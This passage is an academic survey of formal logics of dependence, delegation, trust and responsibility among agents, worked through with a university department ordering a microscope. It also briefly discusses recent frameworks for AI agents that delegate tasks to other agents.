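Suppose the head must decide whether to pay and the supplier whether to ship, each without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, both definitions give the same answers:

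| Outcome | Head's payoff | Supplier's payoff | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pays, supplier ships | 2 | 2 | each on the other |
| Head pays, supplier keeps the microscope | 0 | 3 | supplier on head |
| Supplier ships, head keeps the money | 3 | 0 | head on supplier |
| No payment, no microscope | 1 | 1 | each only on itself |

Each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so game theory predicts that both will hold back, although both would prefer that neither did. When neither holds back, dependence forms a cycle in which the head and the supplier depend on each other. A cycle can also be longer, like the loops in NET-PLEX, or contain a single player who is already doing what is best for itself.

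Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal if the players divide into groups, each linked by a cycle of dependence. They prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when the players could exchange control of their strategies so that nobody would then want to change strategy. In their example, a passer-by offers two horsemen $100, to be paid to the owner of the slower horse, and neither will move. A second passer-by tells them to swap horses, and they race. The head and the supplier could also exchange control if the supplier collected the money by direct debit and the head fetched the microscope from the warehouse. Each would then control what it wants, and the purchase would go through.

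Grossi and Turrini define an agreement as a reciprocal outcome together with the exchange of control that would bring it about. An agreement need not benefit anyone. If the head and the supplier already had the direct debit and the warehouse key, giving them back would count as an agreement, even though it would return both to the worst outcome they share. They therefore rank agreements. An agreement fails if some group of players could make another that every member of the group prefers, whatever the remaining players agree among themselves.

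They apply this to three jurors who all want a conviction, but each of whom would rather leave the guilty vote to the others. If nobody votes guilty, each juror gets 1. If two vote guilty, they get 2 each and the third gets 4. If all three do, each gets 3. The outcome with no guilty votes fails the test, because any two jurors can do better by agreeing to vote guilty. The agreement among all three passes, and so do the agreements between two, so the theory does not determine whether one juror can leave the guilty vote to the other two.

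The agreements that pass are exactly those whose outcomes lie in the "core" of a related game in which groups can act only through agreements. The core contains the outcomes that no group is both able and willing to abandon. The theory's predictions are therefore definite, but sometimes weak. Suppose the head and the supplier only have to come to the loading bay on the same day. No choice by one is best for the other in every case, so there are no agreements under the stronger definition. The core then contains every outcome, including those in which they miss each other.

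This version keeps Castelfranchi's idea that one agent depends on another for a result, and it explains why cycles matter for exchange. It also covers threats, which the 1992 definition handled badly. Here, a passer-by depends on a robber for the outcome in which the robber leaves him alone. But this version leaves out why one agent depends on another. In Castelfranchi's account, the head needs the supplier because the head cannot make a microscope, whether or not the supplier ships one. In the game, the head depends on the supplier only in outcomes where the supplier does what is best for the head.

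Grossi and Turrini note that they leave out plans and actions, so a program cannot use their definition to work out which step it is missing or whom to ask for it. The definition also leaves out beliefs. The jurors all know one another's preferences, and the definition cannot represent a supplier who gains influence by persuading the head that nobody else can calibrate the microscope.

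## Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of delegation

A dependence network can show the head of department that the administrator is able to enter an order, but it does not cover the next step, delegation, in which the head leaves the job to the administrator and turns to something else. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, gave three reasons for studying delegation. Agents are often defined as things that carry out tasks on behalf of somebody, which presupposes delegation. An agent's autonomy depends on the kind of delegation it has received. Cooperation requires one agent to delegate a goal and another to adopt it.

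### Weak, mild and strong delegation

Agent x delegates to agent y when x needs or prefers an action of y's and includes it in its own plan. x delegates a task τ = (α, g), the same pair of action and goal used in the definition of power-of. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, hold that delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and that delegating a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even if x doesn't know which.

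Since the definition concerns x's plan, delegation can exist in x's mind alone. It has three grades, which differ in how far y takes part:

- In weak delegation, x exploits something that y will do anyway, and y need not know. The administrator files every quotation that reaches the department's inbox, and the head counts on finding the microscope's quotation there.
- In mild delegation, x prompts y's behaviour without asking for agreement. The head leaves a supplier's brochure on the administrator's desk, expecting the administrator to get curious and ring for the price.
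- In strong delegation, y accepts the task. The head asks for three quotations by Friday and the administrator agrees. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this strict delegation, or a contract.

Weak delegation requires six things of x:

1. x has the goal that τ is achieved.
2. x believes that y has the power to achieve τ.
3. x believes that y will achieve τ in time and, if y has a mind, that y intends to.
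4. x prefers to achieve τ through y.
5. x has the goal of achieving τ through y.
6. As long as x has that goal, x also has the goal of not achieving τ itself.

Items 1 to 4 make up x's trust in y, and items 5 and 6 are x's decision to rely on y. Item 6 separates relying on the administrator from merely hoping for help, because a head who also calls the suppliers has not left the job to anyone. Item 6 no longer holds if the administrator falls ill and the head stops counting on the quotations arriving that way. Item 4 also covers tasks that x could do itself but would rather not.

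In strong delegation, x and y mutually believe that x has these attitudes. Roughly, each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They also mutually believe that y thinks it can achieve τ, has committed itself to x, and intends to achieve τ for x.

Item 3 seems too strict. A head with nobody else to ask may give the job to an administrator who forgets half of what he is told, and most people would call this delegation. Falcone and Sapienza's least selective simulated agents made deals with partners they expected to fail more often than not, and did well as a result. In such cases x believes only that y may achieve τ, so the theory needs degrees of trust.

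### Why the beliefs amount to trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". Before relying on y, x must believe that y is able to do the task and will do it, and that x needs y or is at least better off relying on y. These beliefs lead x to believe that the goal will be achieved. If y has a mind, x's belief that y will do the task depends on believing that y intends to do it, will not change its mind, and thinks itself able to do it.

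They call this trust because the beliefs are evaluations of y and acting on them exposes x to loss. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They reply with an example in which an anxious father asks his son about a young man who is to accompany his daughter. He asks about the young man's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault or the colour of his car. An economist could answer that the father wants whatever information would change the probability, but a theory of trust should also explain why the young man's character changes it and the colour of his car does not.

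Castelfranchi and Falcone nevertheless quantify trust. The degree of x's trust is the product of how strongly x believes four things: that y will have the opportunity, that y has the ability, that y intends to do the task, and that y will persist. If the head is 90 per cent sure of each, the degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If the head instead has no doubts about the administrator but knows that the purchasing system is down a third of the time, the degree is about 0.67. The components are still worth keeping separate, because training or encouragement might help in the first case, whereas in the second somebody has to fix the purchasing system.

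Castelfranchi and Falcone also say that an agent might rely on y in one such situation and not in the other. Their formula cannot explain this, since it gives almost the same number for both. The explanation has to come from limits on single factors, such as their proposal that an agent may refuse to delegate because the possible damage is too great, however unlikely it is and however large the gain. A head might refuse for this reason to let anyone else spend the whole year's budget. The formula also assumes that the four beliefs are independent, which is doubtful, because an administrator who is unsure of his ability is more likely to give up. In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini instead put the components into a modal logic and define comparative trust.

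Trust can be excessive because the head overrates the administrator, or because he judges him correctly but takes too large a risk. A head who keeps collecting references after he has enough evidence to decide wants too much security instead. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is to stop looking when further evidence is not worth the time and effort of getting it.

### How much x leaves to y

Delegation also varies, independently of its grade, in how precisely x specifies the task. In closed delegation, x specifies everything and expects y only to execute it. For example, the head tells the administrator to ring three named firms, ask each for the price of a named model, and type the answers into a form. In open delegation, x only outlines the task or names the result, such as "get us a fair price", and y chooses the plan. A task may also be open about timing. For example, if the head says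 "chase the supplier if necessary", the administrator judges whether it is necessary.

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe open delegation as delegation "to bring it about that" something is so, and Jones and Sergot's Ex has the same reading. Ex leaves out the means, so a duty such as OEaQ, for the administrator to get the quotations on file, fits open delegation well. Specifying a closed task would require further formulas.

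People delegate openly partly because they lack the skill or time to specify the details and, more interestingly, because they do not know what the circumstances will be. For example, the head cannot say in advance what to do if a firm has closed. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some extent, since y must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. If x also delegates only part of a plan, it can happen that nobody knows the whole plan, although each part is known to somebody. The administrator may not know what the microscope is for, and the head may not know how the order got into the system.

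*SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on language models that hand parts of a long research task to separate copies of themselves, cites the 1998 theory for what a delegating agent has to judge. The agent must decide when to delegate, how to divide the work, what context the other agent needs to work alone, and how to fit the results together. A language model in this setup delegates because it lacks room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. In Castelfranchi's terms, it depends on the copy for a resource rather than a skill, so the copy need not be better at anything than the model.

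Delegating a task leaves open who will check that y has done it. The head may check the file personally, ask the administrator to report back, ask the finance office to check, or do without a check. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these four options as a separate dimension of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that uses the 1998 paper as its reference for delegation, also distinguishes the detail of a request, the autonomy it grants and the monitoring of the work. It adds features of the task, such as whether x can easily verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. If a program can check a mathematical proof, x can delegate the proof to an agent that it does not trust. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive supervision. These features are a useful addition to the theory, whose formula for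 trust covers y's chances of success but not x's chances of noticing a failure.

### Doing less, more or something else

Goal adoption is the counterpart of delegation on y's side. Because y has the goal for x's sake, y keeps it only as long as x does. For example, the administrator stops collecting quotations when the head no longer wants a microscope. Adoption can also be one-sided, as when the administrator helps without the head's knowledge.

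What y adopts may differ from what x delegated. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023) lists seven levels of help from the later form of the theory. Suppose that the head has asked for quotations from three listed firms:

| Level | Definition | What the administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | y does exactly what x delegated | Gets the three quotations |
| Sub-help | y achieves only part of it | Gets two |
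| Overhelp | y goes beyond it without changing x's plan | Gets all three and fills in the order form |
| Critical help | y achieves the result by a different action or plan | Gets three, one of them from a firm that is not on the list |
| Critical sub-help | y achieves part of it by a different action or plan | Gets two, one of them from an unlisted firm |
| Critical overhelp | y goes beyond it and changes the action or plan | Gets three, one from an unlisted firm, and fills in the form |
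| Hyper-critical help | y serves a goal or interest that x had not considered, and does not deliver what x delegated | Sees that the purchase would leave no money for the technician's contract, and books time on the hospital's microscope instead |

Falcone and Castelfranchi regard an agent that can give more than literal help as a collaborator rather than a tool. They accept that the more intelligent and autonomous y is, the less likely it is to do exactly what x expected. Tomašev and colleagues worry instead that an AI model that tends to please and follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge a request, even one from another AI agent. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may then pass a small misunderstanding on to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to query, which in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms means that agents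 should not always give literal help.

### The fourth firm

In the example of critical help, one listed firm has raised its price, so the administrator drops it and asks a fourth firm, which offers the same microscope for £4,000 less. The head wanted the administrator to ask the listed firms (action α) in order to get three quotations (result g). The administrator has adopted g but performs a different action, α′, so the head's goal that the administrator do α fails, even though the administrator acted entirely for the head's benefit. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict.

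Usually nothing comes of it, because the head expects some initiative and has "entitled" the administrator to it. This means that both know that the head is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. If the head does object, there are three possible grounds:

- **Coordination.** The technician, relying on the list, has already arranged a demonstration with the firm that the administrator dropped, and has wasted a day.
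- **Results.** The head believes that the fourth firm never delivers on time, so its quotation is useless.
- **Role.** The head agrees that the new price is better but holds that choosing the firms is the head's job.

The administrator could have avoided the wasted day by knowing the rest of the plan, and the fourth firm's delivery record would settle the dispute about results. Neither would settle the dispute about roles, which Falcone and Castelfranchi concede goes beyond their analysis of plans. Jones and Sergot's logic can at least express this dispute. If N is "a quotation from an unlisted firm is on file", the head maintains ¬PEaN, that the administrator may not bring this about, and the administrator maintains PEaN.

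*Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) studies these conflicts but leaves out misunderstandings and the helper's personal interests. So if the administrator's cousin owns the fourth firm, the theory doesn't cover the case, although the head sees exactly the same action. This is a serious limit in practice, because the head has to work out which case it is before deciding how to react.

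*Redefining User Expectations* tested 84 visitors' reactions to critical help at an exhibition centre in Rome. Nao, a small humanoid robot, asked each visitor about their favourite and least favourite artistic periods and their tolerance of crowds, and offered two virtual tours in random order. The literal tour showed the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. The critical tour could include major works from other periods, chosen partly to avoid rooms that the simulation had made crowded and noisy. Visitors rated the critical tour roughly 12 per cent higher, but they were more surprised by the critical help and about 9 per cent less satisfied with the robot's behaviour when it gave that help.

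The theory would predict this pattern of a better result together with some annoyance at how y reached it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison of the tours controls for satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, which critical help lowered, so the unadjusted difference between the tours is probably smaller. Follow-up comparisons showed a reliable difference only among visitors who took the critical tour first, although the paper's discussion describes the finding as independent of order. Visitors rated the robot's behaviour by how satisfied they were with its choice compared with the habits they had expressed, which favours a robot that keeps to those habits.

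### Adjusting autonomy during the task

Neither x nor y has to keep to the original arrangement. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, list four things that can change: how open the delegation is, how much x monitors and intervenes, whether y may reopen the negotiation, and how strong the delegation is. These can vary separately. The administrator may be free to choose the firms but not to come back and argue about the deadline. Either agent can make a change, in either direction, and each change depends on a belief:

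| Who makes the change | y gets less autonomy | y gets more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| x | x has lost trust in y or in the circumstances. After a mistake in one quotation, the head asks to see the others before they go on file. | x has come to trust y more on some part of the task. The head lets the administrator choose the firms next time. |
| y | y has less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than x has. The administrator asks the head to choose between two types of lens. | y has more confidence in itself or in the circumstances than x has. The administrator negotiates a discount without being asked. |

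Since trust has components, x can adjust how it delegates one part of a task without changing the rest. A head who trusts the administrator to find firms but not to compare technical specifications can leave the search open and take the comparison back. This is an advantage over a single figure for trust, from which the head could tell only whether to delegate more or less.

An agent that departs from a request also needs to be confident that it understands what x wants. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore designed a robot that learns how much to trust its own interpretation of the user. In the microscope case, an administrator who is an expert in purchasing but misjudges the head's priorities should keep to the list.

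According to the theory, y takes on more because it thinks better of itself than x does, but the theory does not settle whether y is right. An administrator who overrates himself will expand his own task in exactly the cases where he ought to ask. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, so a model's confidence alone would be a poor reason for it to grant itself more freedom.

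### Two logics of delegation

*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard, Castelfranchi and a colleague, 2007) translates part of the theory into a stit logic with beliefs and preferences. Bel_xA means that x believes A, Pref_xA that x wants A, and FA that A will be true at some time. As before, [y]A means that y sees to it that A. [−x]A means that all agents except x together see to it that A, so A holds whatever x now does.

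They begin with intention. Under an influential earlier definition by Cohen and Levesque, somebody who plans a trip to a shoe shop and wants a sunny weekend turns out to intend that the weekend be sunny. To exclude this, Lorini and colleagues define Int_xA, "x intends that A", by three conditions:

- Pref_xFA: x wants A to come about.
- ¬Bel_xA: x does not believe that A is already so.
- Bel_x¬[−x]FA: x believes that the others will not ensure A without x's intervention.

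They then define two kinds of delegation. In both, x wants y to see to it that A (Pref_xF[y]A) and does not believe that A already holds. In passive delegation, x thinks it possible that y will do this whatever x does now (¬Bel_x¬[−x]F[y]A). In active delegation, x believes that y will not do it without x's intervention (Bel_x¬[−x]F[y]A) and does not believe that A will come about without y.

Two theorems follow. The first is that in passive delegation, x intends neither that A nor that y sees to it that A, because both intentions require x to believe that its own intervention is necessary, and x thinks it may not be. So a head who waits for the administrator's routine filing wants the quotation on file but does not intend it, which seems right. The second is that in active delegation, x does intend that y sees to it that A.

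Passive delegation corresponds to the weak grade but is broader, because it requires only that x thinks y's action is possible, whereas weak delegation requires x to believe that y will act. If the head would like the supplier to donate a microscope and thinks there is a tiny chance of it, the head has passively delegated the donation. Active delegation covers both the mild and the strong grades, since the logic has no formula for y's agreement. The brochure on the desk and the accepted request therefore both count as active delegation.

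A cautious head causes more trouble:

1. The head wants the administrator to put the quotations on file, and they are not there yet.
2. The head thinks that the administrator may do this unprompted, but asks anyway, to be safe.
3. By the definitions, this is passive delegation, because the head does not believe that asking is necessary.
4. By the theorem, the head does not intend that the administrator put the quotations on file.

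But the head has just asked for that. The definitions depend on whether x believes its influence is necessary, even though the weak and mild grades differ in whether x exerts any influence.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, object that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the communicative side of delegation implicit. In their logic, x delegates α to y by request when all of the following hold:

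- x performs some act β, such as speaking.
- x wants y to do α next.
- By doing β, x intends to communicate to y that x is relying on y to do α and that y now has permission to do it.
- x has the power to give that permission by doing β.
- Until then, α was forbidden to y.

In delegation by order, an obligation replaces the permission, and y must not already have had the obligation. Their example of a request is a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car. Their example of an order is a company president who sends an employee to a meeting with journalists.

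The mechanic's case fits the definition because nobody may take a stranger's car apart uninvited. The administrator's case does not, because anyone may ask a firm for a price, so the head's request changes no prohibition. An order to collect quotations does not count as delegation either if that is already one of the administrator's duties. Much of the ordinary office work that people pass to one another therefore falls outside both definitions. Both definitions also differ from strong delegation because neither requires y to accept.

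Longin and Nguyen's charge that the theory misses the communicative nature of delegation is fair only for strong delegation, because weak delegation requires no communication. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi (2009) describes his notion as broader than the institutional one, in which x also empowers y and passes on resources and some responsibility. Longin and Nguyen's notion is closer to the institutional one. They say the power to permit or oblige comes from rules of the kind Jones and Sergot analysed, but they do not formalise those rules. Their formula expresses only that the permission exists after x's act.

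Each of the two logics also represents only one part of Falcone and Castelfranchi's task, which combines an action and a result. Lorini and colleagues represent y's task only by its result, so they can express only open delegation. Longin and Nguyen mention a result in their informal account, but their formulas contain only the action, so they can express only closed delegation. Neither logic can therefore express the administrator's critical help, in which y changes the action to achieve the same result.

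## Who is responsible after a task or a power is handed over

Norman and Reed can express the administrator's critical help because their logic of delegation has one operator for results and another for actions. SxA means x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A. Txα means x is responsible for the performance of the action α, whoever performs it. If Q is "three quotations are on file" and α is "asking the three listed firms for prices", the administrator a has given critical help when SaQ ∧ ¬Taα.

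The head may also hand over a power, such as letting the administrator sign orders in the head's name. Who then owes the supplier money does not depend on who did the work. Like most people, Longin and Nguyen use "delegation" for handing over both tasks and powers. But handing over a task makes another person responsible as well, while handing over a power lets one person's act create a duty for someone else.

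### Acting through another

Norman and Reed give S and T the same axioms. For S, the ones that matter are:

- SxA → A. If x is responsible for A, then A is so.
- Sx(A ∧ B) ↔ (SxA ∧ SxB). Being responsible for two results together is the same as being responsible for each.
- If A and B are logically equivalent, SxA ↔ SxB. Rewording a result does not change who is responsible for it.

The first axiom gives "responsible" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday use. Since ShQ implies Q, a head who should have obtained quotations but got none is not responsible for them in this sense.

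Two principles cover delegation. SxSyA → SxA means that if x is responsible for y's being responsible for a result, x is responsible for the result. SxTyα → Txα is the counterpart for actions. The logician Brian Chellas had earlier taken the idea from a legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*: whoever acts through another acts himself. Norman and Reed present both principles as axioms, but the one about results already follows from the rest:

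1. SyA → A, by the success axiom.
2. So SyA is logically equivalent to SyA ∧ A.
3. By rewording, SxSyA is equivalent to Sx(SyA ∧ A).
4. Splitting the conjunction gives SxA.

Anyone who accepts the splitting axiom therefore accepts the maxim. Jones and Sergot's action logic has no such axiom, so Santos and Carmo had to assume their version of the maxim separately. The principle about actions does need its own axiom, because it leads from S to T.

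Suppose the head h tells the administrator to get the assistant b to collect the quotations, and everything goes to plan:

1. ShSaSbQ.
2. SaSbQ, from 1 by the success axiom.
3. SbQ, from 2 by the success axiom, so the assistant is responsible.
4. SaQ, from 2 by the maxim, so the administrator is responsible too.
5. ShSbQ, from 1 by the maxim.
6. ShQ, from 5 by the maxim, so the head is as well.

Everyone in the chain remains responsible, however long it is. Norman and Reed call this a transfer of responsibility, but by these axioms the head keeps it and two other people acquire it.

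More often the head asks only the administrator, who then passes the job on. The formulas are now ShSaQ and SaSbQ. Under these, all three are still responsible for the quotations, but ShSbQ no longer follows, so the head is not responsible for the assistant having the job. This matters if the assistant should not have it, perhaps because her brother works for one of the suppliers.

Norman and Reed derive such formulas from orders. The head's order commits the administrator to the head. If the administrator then satisfies the order "whole-heartedly", a term from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, a rule of the logic gives ShTaα, from which Taα and Thα follow. Roughly, people satisfy an order whole-heartedly if at every later moment they have a plan that would fulfil it and they act on that plan. The administrator does not satisfy the order in this sense if the quotations reach the file by luck.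 The plan may be to give somebody else an order, so one delegation can contain another.

If the assistant forgets the job, nobody has asked the firms for prices, and by the success axiom nobody is responsible for α. But the assistant was still committed to the administrator to be responsible for α, the administrator had the same commitment to the head, and the head had it as a duty of the post. All three have therefore failed in their forward-looking responsibility, and each answers to somebody different.

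Norman and Reed deliberately leave open who deserves the blame. If an aircraft's control system fails and the plane crashes, an inquiry may find that the manufacturers failed in their responsibility to provide a safe aircraft. To blame the designers in particular, the inquiry would need a model of causes that also covers testing and the other stages of development. For a similar reason, Norman and Reed include no axiom for inferring an action's effects from the action, since asking for prices, for example, does not logically guarantee quotations.

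A head who chose the administrator for his discretion may not want him to pass the job on. People delegate by ordering, asking or hinting, so the head cannot prevent delegation by forbidding a single act. Norman and Reed therefore forbid the outcome. The head orders Taα together with ¬SaTzα for every other agent z, so the administrator must be responsible for α and must not be responsible for anyone else being responsible for it. He has not disobeyed if a colleague has already set the assistant to ask for the same prices. Ordering him to do the job in person would be weaker, because he could do it and also set the assistant to do it.

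### Orders that take time

All these formulas describe a single moment, but the head may give the order on Monday and receive the quotations on Friday. Norman and Reed add the operator F, where FA means that A is true at some point in a possible future. They accept SxFSyA → SxFA, which means that if x is responsible for making it possible that y will be responsible for A, then x is responsible for making A possible. They reject the stronger conclusion FSxA, which means that x may come to be responsible for A itself.

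Their example is a mental health consultant who releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. They assume that it is possible for the patient to commit the murders if and only if it is possible for him to be at home. Then:

1. The consultant is responsible for its being possible that the patient is at home.
2. By the assumption, the consultant is responsible for its being possible that the patient is responsible for the murders.
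3. By the axiom they accept, the consultant is responsible for its being possible that somebody murders the family.
4. By the axiom they reject, it is possible that the consultant is responsible for the murders.

Norman and Reed associate the third line with negligence and the fourth with more serious charges, and they are surely right not to want the fourth. But the third line concerns only what could happen, so it is just as true of a consultant whose patient goes home and lives quietly. Norman and Reed therefore say that blame would also depend on what the consultant could foresee. Strictly, the second line does not follow either, because the rewording rule applies only to logical equivalents, and a prognosis is not a truth of logic.

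By itself, the accepted axiom looks too weak for ordinary delegation. On Monday it makes the head responsible only for the possibility of quotations, and a head usually wants credit for more than that. The rule about orders adds the missing responsibility. When the administrator has whole-heartedly satisfied the order on Friday, the rule gives ShTaα, and the maxim gives Thα. The consultant gave the patient no order, so the rule never applies to the murders. Whether an order was given seems the right way to distinguish the two cases.

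### Orders to a group

If the head writes to both the administrator and the assistant, the order may be meant for each of them or for either of them. Norman and Reed consider a weak and a joint reading of each kind:

| Order | Weak reading | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Each of you" | SaA ∧ SbA | Sa(SaA ∧ SbA) ∧ Sb(SaA ∧ SbA) |
| "One of you" | SaA ∨ SbA | Sa(SaA ∨ SbA) ∧ Sb(SaA ∨ SbA) |

They illustrate the first row with two colleagues who must each hand in a timesheet. On the weak reading, a colleague who hands hers in has done her part, even if the other is late. On the joint reading, each must also see to it that the other is on time. The example suits actions better than results. By the success axiom, A must be true if either person is responsible for it, so a single letter cannot represent both timesheets when one is missing.

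In the second row's example, one of two colleagues must prepare a presentation. On the weak reading, if neither prepares it, the order is unmet but neither has failed in a duty of their own. The fence by-law had the same gap, which is why Carmo rejected duties on "some member" of a group. The joint reading fills the gap by making each colleague responsible for there being somebody who prepares the presentation.

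With the repair, Sa(SaA ∨ SbA) implies SaA by the same steps that gave the maxim, because A is true if either colleague is responsible for it. Oddly, this means that when an order that "someone shut the door" is satisfied, everybody in the room is responsible for the door's being shut, including those who stayed in their chairs. Hamblin's idea makes this less strange, because "get up unless somebody else does" is a plan that would fulfil the order, and a person who acts on it may never have to move. Somebody who was not listening has no such plan, so on the joint reading the order remains unsatisfied even though the door is shut, which is unfair to whoever shut it.

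The head can also ask for a team, for example by ordering that at least two of three people attend a meeting. Each of the three is then responsible for seeing that at least two attend. If two agree to go and one falls ill, the third can infer from the order that he now has to go, without waiting for the head to tell him.

### The objection from stit logic

In Belnap and Perloff's stit logic, one agent cannot see to another's seeing to something, because agents choose independently of one another:

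1. Suppose that y sees to it that A. This requires that y had another choice, under which A might have been false.
2. Whatever x chooses, all of y's choices remain possible.
3. So x's choice leaves open that y takes the other option, and in that case y does not see to it that A.
4. Hence x's choice does not guarantee that y sees to it that A.

Giving the order earlier does not help, because if the administrator can still refuse on Friday, the head's choice on Monday leaves open a future in which he refuses.

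Norman and Reed cite Chellas for the result that SxSyA is then false for any two different agents, and conclude that Belnap and Perloff cannot accept the maxim. Strictly, SxSyA → SxA becomes trivially true because its first half is never true, but a principle that never applies is no use for describing an office.

The argument is sound if S means "guarantees by its choice", but Norman and Reed do not need that meaning. In their semantics, each agent has in each state a list of the results it is responsible for, and the list is defined without reference to choices. They hold the head responsible because the administrator followed the order, not because he was unable to refuse. A stit logician could agree that the head should answer for the quotations, but would add that this is a rule about responsibility and not a fact about who did what.

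The disagreement matters less for blame than it seems to, because the administrator who carries out a bad order is responsible under both views, and Norman and Reed's rule makes the head responsible too. It matters more for planning. A program that has to work out whether the head can guarantee quotations by Friday should use the stit logicians' view, because giving an order doesn't guarantee that it will be carried out.

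The two sides also disagree about letting things happen. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it. Norman and Reed accept this only for one's own actions. In their example, a girl, Autumn Jane, sees to it that she is not responsible for preventing people from throwing mud pies at her, but this does not make her responsible for the throwing. Similarly, a head who decides not to stop the assistant from ringing suppliers has not acted through the assistant.

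### Binding somebody else

The maxim explains why the head shares responsibility for the administrator's work, but not how the administrator's signature can put the university in debt. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) discusses cases in which one agent's act counts as another's. A corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and a homeowner can give someone a power of attorney to complete a sale. Jones and Sergot showed that influencing the holder of a power does not give the influencer that power, so cases like these need a separate rule.

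Gelati, Rotolo, Sartor and Governatori analysed such rules by adding an operator for proclamations, as Governatori and Rotolo recount. The formula procxA means that x proclaims that A. A proclamation is only an attempt to bring about A, since anybody can announce that the university has ordered a microscope. An agent has declarative power if it can create duties, permissions or powers for others just by proclaiming them. This requires a rule that makes the proclamation effective, such as procxA ⇒s EᵈxA, where Eᵈ is the operator for direct action.

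Representation is the capacity to act in somebody else's name, and it takes two forms:

- procx(procyA) ⇒s EᵈxprocyA. If x proclaims that y proclaims A, this counts as x's making it so that y proclaims A.
- procx(EᵈyA) ⇒s EᵈxEᵈyA. If x proclaims that y brings about A, this counts as x's making it so that y brings about A.

Suppose the administrator signs the microscope order "for the head of department". Under the first rule, the head has officially proclaimed that the university orders the microscope, even if the head was absent. The head's own declarative power makes that proclamation effective. If the head's term ended yesterday, the signature still produces an official proclamation by the former head, but it has no effect. The second rule does not require the represented party to be able to proclaim anything, so it suits those who cannot act for themselves, such as a young child with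 a guardian or the university itself.

Governatori and Rotolo also use the principle that whoever directly gets another to do something has not done it directly. Let M be "the microscope is on order". We can derive EᵈhM and ¬EᵈaM from EᵈaEᵈhM, so the head has ordered the microscope and the administrator has not. With the quotations, by contrast, both of them were responsible for the result. This difference is desirable because everybody who took part in a task should be responsible for it, but a clerk who signs for a university should not have to pay for its microscope.

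A mandate, in the analysis by Gelati and colleagues, is the duty to act as somebody has requested. It is separate from representation, so the administrator can have either without the other:

| Administrator's position | Does his signature bind the university? | Has he broken a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to represent, and a mandate to order | yes | no |
| Power to represent, and permission but no mandate | yes | no, and he could have left the order alone |
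| Power to represent, but the head has forbidden this order | yes | yes, and he must answer to the head |
| Mandate to order, but no power to represent | no | yes, unless he gets somebody with the power to sign |

The third row describes the same kind of case as the department head's forbidden July order, one level down. The case in the last row can arise from carelessness. In the University of Bath's list of signatories, only some entries allow the officer to delegate. An officer under one of the other entries who tells a colleague they may sign has presumably given permission without power. If the law protects a supplier who reasonably trusted the signature, it does so through a further counts-as rule that has the supplier's trust as one of its conditions.

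In Governatori and Rotolo's invoice example, the finance department can proclaim that the shipping department prepares an invoice. For ordinary orders, a shipping clerk's signature then counts as finance's own work, and the goods are shipped. For special orders, an overriding rule prevents the signature from counting as finance's work, so the goods stay in the warehouse even though the clerk did what finance asked.

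A head who authorises a representative keeps their own power. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, whose logic Norman and Reed discuss, instead treat delegation as passing control over a fact from one agent to another. This fits a head who resigns in favour of a successor better than one who authorises an administrator.

### Permission to speak for another

The same problem arises when a computer system must determine whose statements give access to a file. *Permission to Speak* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2009) describes an administrator who controls the deletion of shared files and wants each group's leader to decide for that group. The system cannot accept the rule "if the leader says delete, the administrator says delete" from anybody who enters it, because the leader could enter it too. So an agent may add only its own statements to the policy, and an axiom must turn some of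 these into working rules.

The usual choice is the hand-off axiom. If x says "if A, then x says B", then it is true that if A, x says B. Dinesh and colleagues repeat an objection by Martín Abadi, a computer scientist, which one can reconstruct as follows:

1. Suppose that x says A.
2. A implies that if A is false, anything follows. So x also says that if A is false, x says B.
3. By hand-off, if A is false, x says B.

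Since B can be any sentence, one false statement by the administrator would grant every request that the administrator controls. Researchers have usually avoided this by replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Dinesh and colleagues keep classical logic and replace hand-off with an axiom about permission: if x says that y is permitted to say A, and y says A, then x says A. If y is permitted to say anything, even a contradiction, y speaks for x on every subject.

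The axiom handles chains of powers well. Suppose a hospital lets a patient empower her mother to decide who sees the patient's records, and let A be "the doctor may see the records":

1. The hospital says that the patient may say that the mother may say A.
2. The patient says that the mother may say A.
3. So the hospital says that the mother may say A.
4. The mother says A.
5. So the hospital says A, and the doctor gets access.

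The hospital must allow each step at which a power is passed on. If it had let the patient decide only for herself, her statement about her mother would have no effect, whereas a task can pass to anyone who will do it. Dinesh and colleagues argue that the definition by Gelati and colleagues fails at the last step, because it makes the mother's power official in the hospital without making it one she can use. The same problem arose with the vice-chancellor's letter of appointment in Jones and Sergot's logic. Dinesh and colleagues avoid it by defining every power in terms of what the hospital says.

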